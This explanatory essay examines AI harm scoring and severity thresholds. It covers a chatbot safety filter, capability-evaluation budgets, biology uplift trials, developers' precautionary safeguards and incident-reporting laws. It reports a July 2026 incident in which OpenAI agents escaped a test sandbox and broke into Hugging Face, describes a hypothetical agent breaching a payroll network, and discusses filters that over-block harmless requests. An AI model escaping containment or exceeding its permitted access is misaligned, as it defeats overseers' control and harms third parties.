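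Some AI developers have begun to build worst-case defaults into safety software. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies before the user sees them. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled the filter's four rules, one of which requires the reply to include a US emergency number, 988 or 911, if the user may be in crisis.

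To apply the rules, the filter needs 16 facts about the conversation, such as whether the user shows signs of crisis and whether the reply recommends seeing a professional. A language model supplies 15 of them, and a text search finds the emergency numbers. If the model can't determine a fact, the software enters the more cautious value. It treats a possible crisis as a real one, unclear distress as high and an uncertain referral as missing. Engineers call this "failing closed", like a door that locks when the power goes out.

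The researchers tested the filter on 500 prompts that sounded risky but that most of seven safety models had classified as not harmful. They then recalculated the results using two other ways of treating unknown facts.

| Treatment of unknown facts | Passed unchanged | Referral added | Blocked | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the cautious value | 56 | 364 | 80 | 0 |
| Treat as harmless | 471 | 5 | 24 | 0 |
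| Ask a person to review | 56 | 0 | 13 | 431 |

The cautious default more than tripled the number of blocked replies, from 24 to 80. The researchers had reworded their instructions to the language model to make the filter more precise, partly by narrowing the definition of acute distress. In 56 conversations, the model then did not determine whether the user was in acute distress. The default treated all 56 as crises, so the filter blocked 56 more replies.

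Lyu and colleagues have no evidence on whether the cautious default catches any crisis that the alternatives would miss. In a separate sample of 294 conversations, treating unknown facts as harmless changed only two outcomes. The trainees agreed in August 2026 to keep the default after seeing how much more it blocked. That could be reasonable, since missing a suicidal user is much worse than blocking a harmless reply. But without knowing how many crises the default catches, nobody can tell whether it is worth 56 extra blocks in 500.

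When the default adds a line suggesting professional help, it is a small nuisance, but when it blocks an answer, the user may lose something they needed. The developers could keep the cautious value for referrals and require clearer evidence before blocking, though they would need to test whether this change missed real crises.

The filter also doesn't reliably distinguish "no" from "unknown". Its instructions don't specify whether the language model should answer "none" or "undetermined" when a user mentions no distress. Of the 364 added referrals, 359 came from undetermined levels of distress or impairment. Some of those users may have given no sign of distress, and clearer instructions might remove many of the referrals without making the filter less cautious in cases of real doubt. Lyu and colleagues have not tested this, and they conclude that the filter is not ready for public use.

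## Tests of advanced models: low measurements, precautionary decisions

Companies that build advanced AI models also have to rate hazards before anyone gets hurt. They test whether a new model could, for example, break into a computer network or help an amateur make a biological weapon. They then use the results to choose the model's safeguards.

A model that completes a task can do it, at least under the test's conditions. Failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and time testers gave it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on a model that can browse the web and run code, therefore describes its evaluations as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". Better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more capabilities.

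In an example from the same report, SecureBio, a biosecurity group, was testing the model when the product apparently changed. The model began to answer after one step of about 15 seconds instead of searching and reasoning at length. On the affected questions, it scored below o3, an older OpenAI model. That score understated the model's true ability.

Scores can also be too high. A model with web access may find a test's answers online, and OpenAI flags the evaluations where it suspects this happened. Actual harm may also be lower than a test score suggests, because somebody would still have to carry out the work.

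### How much a bigger budget changes the score

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' scores depend on the amount of computation testers allow. The team, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran up to 12 models on seven sets of difficult tasks. They allowed many more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than testers usually do, and let models submit answers repeatedly.

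| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

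Testers can't apply a standard correction, because the gains from larger budgets differ so much. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is also rough, since it comes from only 12 problems and varies widely between models.

The gain from a larger budget also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25 percent. The table shows much smaller gains because it starts from the top of the usual range. A tester who stops at 1 million tokens therefore misses much more of a model's capability than one who stops at 7 million.

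Some of the higher scores may exceed what a user would get in practice. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later changed its answer. In half of the runs on these five tests, they also told it whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. The feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, but less realistic for a question whose answer the user can't check.

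In cybersecurity, the token budget for a test can determine whether a model passes a threshold. AISI estimates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best current models, the estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If a safeguard were required above 8 hours, it would apply only with the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, according to AISI.

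Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Over the past year, the upward trend in estimated task length has been about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget than at the small one. Testing every model at the same small budget can therefore hide part of the progress between generations.

If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the result is clearly a lower bound. Scores that have levelled off are better evidence of a limit, though McFadyen and colleagues caution that other tools or ways of dividing the budget might still raise them.

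### Novices with and without AI

Researchers measure how much a model would help people by comparing people who have AI with people who don't, because testing the model alone can't show this. OpenAI ran an early trial like this in 2024, using written planning tasks. People with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. Critics argued that the correction was too strict. Later trials have used much stronger models.

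*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and divided them at random into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

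The study's main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Both "AI gave no significant uplift" and "the trial did not exclude a sizeable uplift" describe this result correctly. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, a ratio of 2.62 would mean about 17 percent succeed with it. Two more successes in the AI group would have moved the best estimate from 0.79 to 1.18. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

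The trial provided better evidence about how often novices succeed than about how much AI helps them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it, a ratio of 2.25. That ratio is inside the trial's interval, so the result is hardly evidence against it. But a 27 percent success rate would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, and there were four. The forecasters almost certainly overestimated what novices could do with AI in eight weeks, though they may have been right about how much it helps. Several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat, according to a co-author's account of the trial published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. That was reasonable, because the danger depends more on how many people could succeed than on the ratio.

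Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same people took part throughout and had to complete the early steps to reach the later ones. The researchers added the combined analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Still, an assessor who entered "no uplift" based on this trial would be scoring low.

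AI made a much larger difference on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The study describes them as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

One explanation for the gap is that people can't easily turn a model's good answers into skilled laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may overstate how much AI helps in practice. Their trial could also have understated that help, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and practised users might do better. Other conditions made success easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to find equipment and materials and get past the models' filters. METR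 concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

A bigger trial could narrow the range. If AI makes no difference and 6.6 percent of people succeed either way, researchers would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as Active Site had, for an 80 percent chance that the interval's upper limit falls below 2. The models tested would probably be out of date by the time the trial ended. Even during the 2025 trial, according to METR, developers launched four new frontier models.

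### Safeguards without proof of danger

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger safeguards without waiting for a significant result. A company that waited would have released several generations of models before it got one.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from set thresholds. One threshold concerned help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that when the company released Claude Opus 4 that month, it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. Anthropic therefore applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, which included more than 100 security controls, mainly against theft of the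 model, and filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers.

Anthropic called this decision proactive and said it might remove the protections if further tests put the model below the threshold. But Anthropic also said its policy required the higher standard whenever it had not determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Missing evidence therefore counted against release under the weaker safeguards, much as the National Vulnerability Database gives its top score to a flaw with no details.

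Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level it defines as meaningfully helping a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. The model correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. But on 350 troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models.

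OpenAI reasoned that each recent improvement might look minor, but that together they could take a model past the threshold. Comparing each model only with the one before can miss this cumulative change. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI made the same choice for GPT-5, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model to get OpenAI's safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity.

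Both companies kept the estimate separate from the decision. They acted as if their models might have the dangerous ability, though neither reported that its models had it. Neither company published the probability of danger at which it would add safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt is enough to trigger them.

### Whether a company can ever rule danger out

No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a rule that applies whenever a company cannot rule out a capability would always apply if read literally. Anthropic read it less literally. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, and the company also ruled out that Opus 4 needed anything stricter than ASL-3. Companies could meet a reasonable standard of proof while models were plainly too weak to be dangerous.

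Showing that the risk is low has since become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results. In a policy update the same month, Anthropic (2026) reported a similar problem with AI that can carry out AI research. Confidently ruling out that its models had reached that threshold was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgements than the company would like.

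Anthropic then rewrote its policy. The 2023 version had committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a developer whose models reach a threshold should make a "strong argument" that those models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This standard still puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

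Anthropic still firmly commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also promises that if it builds a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development until it has a strong argument for safety. This promise may rarely take effect, because a company will seldom be sure what its competitors are about to release.

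In its 2026 model reports, Anthropic also handles doubt differently at different risk levels. It treats its recent leading models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1, and protects them accordingly. The next level, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards unchanged for the version on general release.

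Doubt about the lower threshold led to stronger safeguards in 2025. In 2026, doubt about the higher threshold, CB-2, did not, and Anthropic seems to be acting on its best guess instead. The practical difference may be small, since under the current policy Anthropic would respond to CB-2 by extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and the existing filters already cover a lot. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions gets users switched to an older model. This is a real drawback for students and researchers who ask harmless questions. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 judgement, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and run more tests with human participants.

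### Cost and self-judgement

Critics could predict that a company will drop a precautionary rule once it becomes difficult to follow. Anthropic's record partly fits that prediction. The company says it introduced ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, but that safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without help from governments and other developers. It cites a RAND report that describes the strongest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic changed its policy before its models reached those higher levels.

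Obsolete reported that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the ASL-4 safeguards by the time it reached ASL-3, but had not published a definition when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic dropped the commitment in March 2025, two months before the release, on the grounds that it added unnecessary complexity.

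Anthropic's main defence of the 2026 rewrite is that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also says it could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Admitting that a promise no longer holds is better than quietly weakening it. The argument about competitors is plausible, but a company could use it to justify almost any release. As a modest check on this, Anthropic requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, to approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

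In other cases, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. A critic made the same complaint about OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent*, calling any claim that the company meets its own security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

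The companies have some safeguards against bias. OpenAI let SecureBio and other outside experts test ChatGPT agent and published their findings. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report violations anonymously. These measures make it harder to hide a bad result, but each company still decides how much doubt is acceptable, and it loses sales if it delays a model. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

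## Laws that act only above a set severity

Lawmakers have also set severity thresholds, mostly for harm that has already happened. A company must report harm caused by its AI to a government office if the harm is severe enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", but officials said this incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

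Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought it likely that SB 53 did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. Two require a death or injury, caused either by someone stealing or tampering with a model or by its developer losing control of it. The third requires catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

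The fourth kind of incident requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met all these conditions, because the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and a hack with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties. They also object that officials often can't tell whether an incident meets such conditions without the information a report would provide.

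### From one death to a billion dollars

The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers anything that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One death is enough, and the definition sets no minimum sum for damage to property.

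The EU AI Act also requires companies to report incidents without proof that AI was the cause. Under *Article 73*, the company behind a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. If somebody has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The European Commission's draft guidance includes indirect links. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the example of a faulty AI analysis that injures a patient only after a doctor acts on it.

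A separate duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show they comply, lists similar harms and adds serious cybersecurity breaches.

In the United States, legislators have revised the severity thresholds. An early California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths, but the Assembly's analysis of the final version put the threshold at more than 50. New York's RAISE Act, which also started at 100, now defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does, and so does Illinois's SB 315, according to Arnold and Llerena.

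| Rule | Harm that counts | Link to AI | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One death, or another of the serious harms above | Reasonably likely, or merely suspected after a death | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement |
| EU Code of Practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Established, or suspected with reasonable likelihood | 15 days; 10 after a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure disruption |
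| California's SB 53 | Any injury from theft or loss of control; otherwise more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Harm must result from the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours |

Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* calls New York's reporting requirement more demanding than Europe's. New York's deadlines are shorter in most cases, but a European company has to report many incidents that New York's law does not cover.

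The OECD's definitions have no legal force or deadlines, but governments can build on them. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm, including harm to mental health or reputation. A serious incident involves a death or harm of similar gravity. A disaster disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope, so the same damage could be a disaster in a small town but not in a capital city. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and the category includes near misses.

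The duty for high-risk systems formally began on 2 August 2026, but it may apply to few or no systems yet because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk have been postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending law delayed the main high-risk rules, including these, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act will apply from 2027, as Mengesha and colleagues note.

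Under all these laws, the company first judges whether an incident qualifies. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies now decide how, when and what to report. The laws differ a lot in what happens after a report. A European authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a product recall. In California, the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences are unclear. The California report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, according to the legal text on Counsel Stack.

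### Harm that happened and harm that could

SB 53 also has a threshold for harm that hasn't happened. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, by default every three months. The EU Code similarly asks developers to assess systemic risks before releasing a model and to release it only if they judge those risks acceptable.

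A low harm score affects these thresholds to different degrees.

| What the threshold depends on | Example | Can a low harm score switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| The amount of harm done | California's $1 billion | Yes |
| Any death | The EU's serious incident | Only if the assessor rules out AI as a likely cause |
| Foreseeable risk | California's catastrophic risk | Indirectly, by making the risk look smaller |
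| The size of the model or company | Annual revenue above $500 million | No |

The EU has also banned some AI systems without setting a minimum amount of harm. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a ban applies from 2 December 2026 to systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems built for this purpose, and others where such images are foreseeable and reproducible because the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. In a case like Grok's, a regulator would need evidence about what the system could produce and how well the company had tried to prevent it, but would not need to settle how many images the chatbot had posted.

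### An invented incident under three tests

In an invented incident, an AI agent built on one of the most capable models and running without human supervision breaks into a payroll company's network. The same week, the records of the company's 7,000 business customers are corrupted. A criminal gang was also in the network, and investigators estimate a 70 percent chance that the agent did the damage.

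After two weeks, 1,000 customers have documented losses averaging $200,000, or $200 million in total. A quick survey suggests that the other 6,000 lost about as much each, which would bring the total to $1.4 billion. The investigators think there is a 75 percent chance that the true total exceeds $1 billion. Nobody is hurt. This example assumes that the losses count as property damage and that the threshold is $1 billion.

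If only harm with an established cause counts, the score is zero, because the gang may have done the damage. Even if logs later proved that the agent did it, the documented losses would be only a fifth of the billion-dollar threshold. More than 4,000 other customers would each have to document an average loss for the total to pass it. SB 53's definition doesn't specify whether a developer should use documented or estimated losses. A developer that scored low would conclude that it had nothing to report under the catastrophic-harm category, while one that used the best estimate could decide that it did.

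A 70 percent chance that the agent was responsible would meet the EU's "reasonable likelihood" test on any ordinary reading. The $1.4 billion estimate wouldn't matter much, because the $200 million in documented losses is already hard to call anything but serious. Under the Code of Practice, the developer would have to report the break-in within five days as a cybersecurity breach.

A law could instead combine this test with a billion-dollar threshold. If the doubts about cause and size are independent, the chance that the agent did more than $1 billion in damage is 0.70 × 0.75, or about 53 percent. The law would apply if "reasonable likelihood" meant more likely than not, but not if officials required much more certainty.

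The **foreseeable material risk** test concerns what such a model could do in future, so the developer doesn't need to know who corrupted the records. The agent got into a network where somebody did damage that probably exceeded $1 billion. Even if the gang was to blame, an agent could foreseeably do the same. The developer could still argue that the risk is too small to be "material", and a low score would support that argument. If the developer's risk assessment listed the damage from this break-in as $200 million, a billion-dollar loss would look five times worse than anything on record.

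California's severity test determines which risks a developer must plan for, but meeting it doesn't by itself require an incident report. So a developer could treat a billion-dollar payroll attack as a catastrophic risk in its published safety plan, then decide not to report an actual one because too few customers had documented their losses.

Short deadlines make low scores more likely, because documented losses usually keep rising for months. The early official count of 16 deaths after Hurricane Maria would not have met a threshold of 50. Article 73 partly addresses this by letting companies send an incomplete report first and add to it later. That works because a single death meets the EU's threshold. With a threshold of 50, a company may not know for months that it has anything to report.

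### Many small harms

California's catastrophic-harm category counts only damage from a single incident. If criminals used a model for 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, victims would lose $2 billion, but none of the frauds would come near the category's threshold. A single fraud of $1.1 billion would pass it, though victims would lose little more than half as much.

The same problem affects deaths linked to chatbots. Each suicide is a separate event, so 60 of them over a year would probably not count as one incident with more than 50 deaths. Accurate scoring wouldn't help, because each case would still count as one death. The EU's threshold avoids this, since a single death is enough, but the company still has to suspect that its AI contributed. As with the woman who confided only in a chatbot, the connection may go unnoticed.

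Some definitions cover accumulated harm. Perset and Aranda included the words "series of events" so that many smaller incidents could together count as a serious one. The EU's two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement" covers certain breaches of the law that harm people in several member states. Lawmakers could go further by adding up all the harm from one defect in one model over a year, as car regulators do when they investigate a faulty part. A developer would then have to recognise when separate complaints had the same cause, which is harder for a chatbot's behaviour than for a faulty brake.

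SB 53 excludes other harms because of their type, so no change in the number of deaths or dollars would bring them under the law. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, environmental damage and AI that perpetuates racism or sexism.

### Setting the next threshold without data

Lawmakers who want to revise a threshold need to know how many incidents happen below it, but they will learn little about this from SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services will write an annual anonymised report on the incidents reported to it. If companies report only what the law requires, a year with no reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that a dozen incidents caused $900 million in damage each. An official who took the empty report as evidence of safety would be making the same mistake as a reader who assumes that somebody checked a harm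 scored "Negligible".

A low threshold doesn't guarantee good data either. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. But it did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The Commission then had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

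*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents at all. This may be because the Act exempts testing models before release, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

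### The case for high thresholds

Companies want to know in advance what they must report, and a number is clearer than the word "serious". DLA Piper notes that industry broadly criticised the EU's undefined terms. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A standard that requires proof also protects companies from investigations into harm that their products didn't cause.

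However, a precise threshold is only useful if people can measure what it applies to. In the payroll example, the billion-dollar threshold is clear, but nobody knows the total loss. The EU's test would give the developer a clearer answer, because almost anyone would consider $200 million serious. The test's vagueness matters more for smaller losses, and the Commission could reduce it by publishing a minimum sum for property damage.

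Supporters of high thresholds can also point to regulators' limited staff. Suppose a low threshold would bring in 1,000 reports a year, ten of which reveal a serious danger, and the regulator can investigate 50. If it chose at random, it would find one of these dangerous cases every two years on average. A high threshold might bring in only 20 reports a year, including four of the ten, and the regulator could investigate all 20.

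The high threshold does better in this example because the regulator can't tell which reports matter. If a quick reading let it include five or more of the dangerous cases among the 50 it investigated, the low threshold would do better. The low threshold would also leave a record of the other 950 reports, which could reveal a pattern later. Drug regulators use reports of suspected side effects this way. The argument from capacity is therefore strongest for a new office with few experts, and it weakens if the government hires more.

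Broad reporting duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its own risk assessments reveal, it has a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments and suggest letting companies submit anonymised reports that combine several cases. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports. The Commission already states that a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

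The right threshold depends on what follows a report. Arnold and Llerena would require short reports for a wide range of incidents and keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. This seems right for California, where a report takes little work and leads to no automatic penalty. A recall or a fine can ruin a harmless product, so governments should require more proof before imposing one. The EU's system is harder to judge because a report can lead to a recall within days. But the authority decides whether to order the recall, so the EU can keep a low threshold for reports if officials apply a higher standard to recalls.

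Some companies and politicians now favour wider reporting. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the break-in a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would cover the Hugging Face break-in however much damage it caused.

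### Federal rules

Under SB 53, a federal threshold could replace California's. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident reporting standard as sufficient, and a developer that complied with it would not also have to follow the state's reporting rules.

According to Foxxe Labs, policymakers in Washington are also discussing a process in which officials would have to approve a model before its public release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. A low count of past harm could not by itself stop such a rule from applying, though it could influence how officials assessed the danger.

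## Who gains and who loses from low scores

In the hypothetical payroll attack, a developer that enters only the documented losses leaves the losses of 6,000 customers out of the record and may avoid a report to California. It might choose the lower figure to escape the law, or because it cannot document more. Only the first motive would be bad faith, but the effects are the same.

### Low scores, party by party

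Developers, and the businesses that deploy their systems, gain most when a low score keeps a harm below the severity threshold that would trigger a report or investigation. They can also gain before anyone assigns a score. Casper and colleagues cite common legal advice that companies should not write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If engineers follow this advice, assessors will find less to score. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) recounts a related allegation by four Meta employees, who told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including on children using virtual-reality headsets. They also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

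Careful developers can lose from low scores. If a database rates both their product and a reckless competitor's "Negligible", customers can't see what the extra safety work achieved and have little reason to pay for it.

Database editors and researchers gain a figure they can defend case by case, which saves them arguments with companies. They lose later if someone copies the figure without the words "at least", because readers may then mistake a minimum for the total.

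A company's critics can gain from a low figure too. An advocate who says a product has killed at least 30 people can produce 30 cases, and the company has to dispute them one at a time. If the advocate says it probably killed 150, the company can attack the statistical model and may never have to discuss individual deaths. But the lower figure is less likely to pass a severity threshold.

Low scores help regulators in court, where a decision based on documented harm is easier to defend than one based on an estimate. They also leave a small staff with fewer cases. But if regulators plan around low scores, they will hire too few investigators, and they may get the blame if the harm turns out to be much larger than scored.

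An insurer that sets premiums from documented losses will charge too little if undocumented losses later turn into claims. Insurers therefore normally set money aside for claims that have arisen but nobody has reported yet. But if victims can never prove that AI caused their injuries, the undocumented harm produces no claims, and an insurer loses nothing by ignoring it.

Injured people lose most at the step where someone decides whether AI caused the harm. *A Legal and Epidemiological Consideration of the Causal Relationship* notes that plaintiffs in tobacco lawsuits have had to prove negligence and causation. Suppose a product raises the risk of an illness by half, and 300 of its users fall ill. About 100 of them would have stayed well without it, but nobody can tell which 100. Each of the 300 has roughly a one in three chance of being among them, so under a "more likely than not" standard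 they all lose and the company pays nothing. If the product had tripled the risk, each person's chance would be about two in three. All 300 could win, and the company would pay for about 100 illnesses it did not cause.

Users gain from low scores if the scores help keep a useful product on the market. ITIF (2019), a US think tank that generally favours rapid adoption of technology, argued that policies aimed at hypothetical worst cases would slow the adoption of AI. People who go without a product, such as the women who could not get Bendectin, rarely appear in harm records. However, most people harmed by a chatbot will have been its users, so the two groups overlap.

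### Who gains from high scores

High scores bring more rules, and large companies can more easily afford to comply with them. A $5 million-a-year compliance programme takes 0.01 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in annual sales and 10 percent at one with $50 million. An established developer could therefore welcome a strict law that its smaller competitors can't survive. Lawmakers can limit this advantage by exempting small companies, as California does for some of its requirements.

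Businesses have used precaution against competitors before. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2002) gives the example of European farmers who invoked the principle to hold back American rivals. The American farmers were far more likely to grow genetically modified crops.

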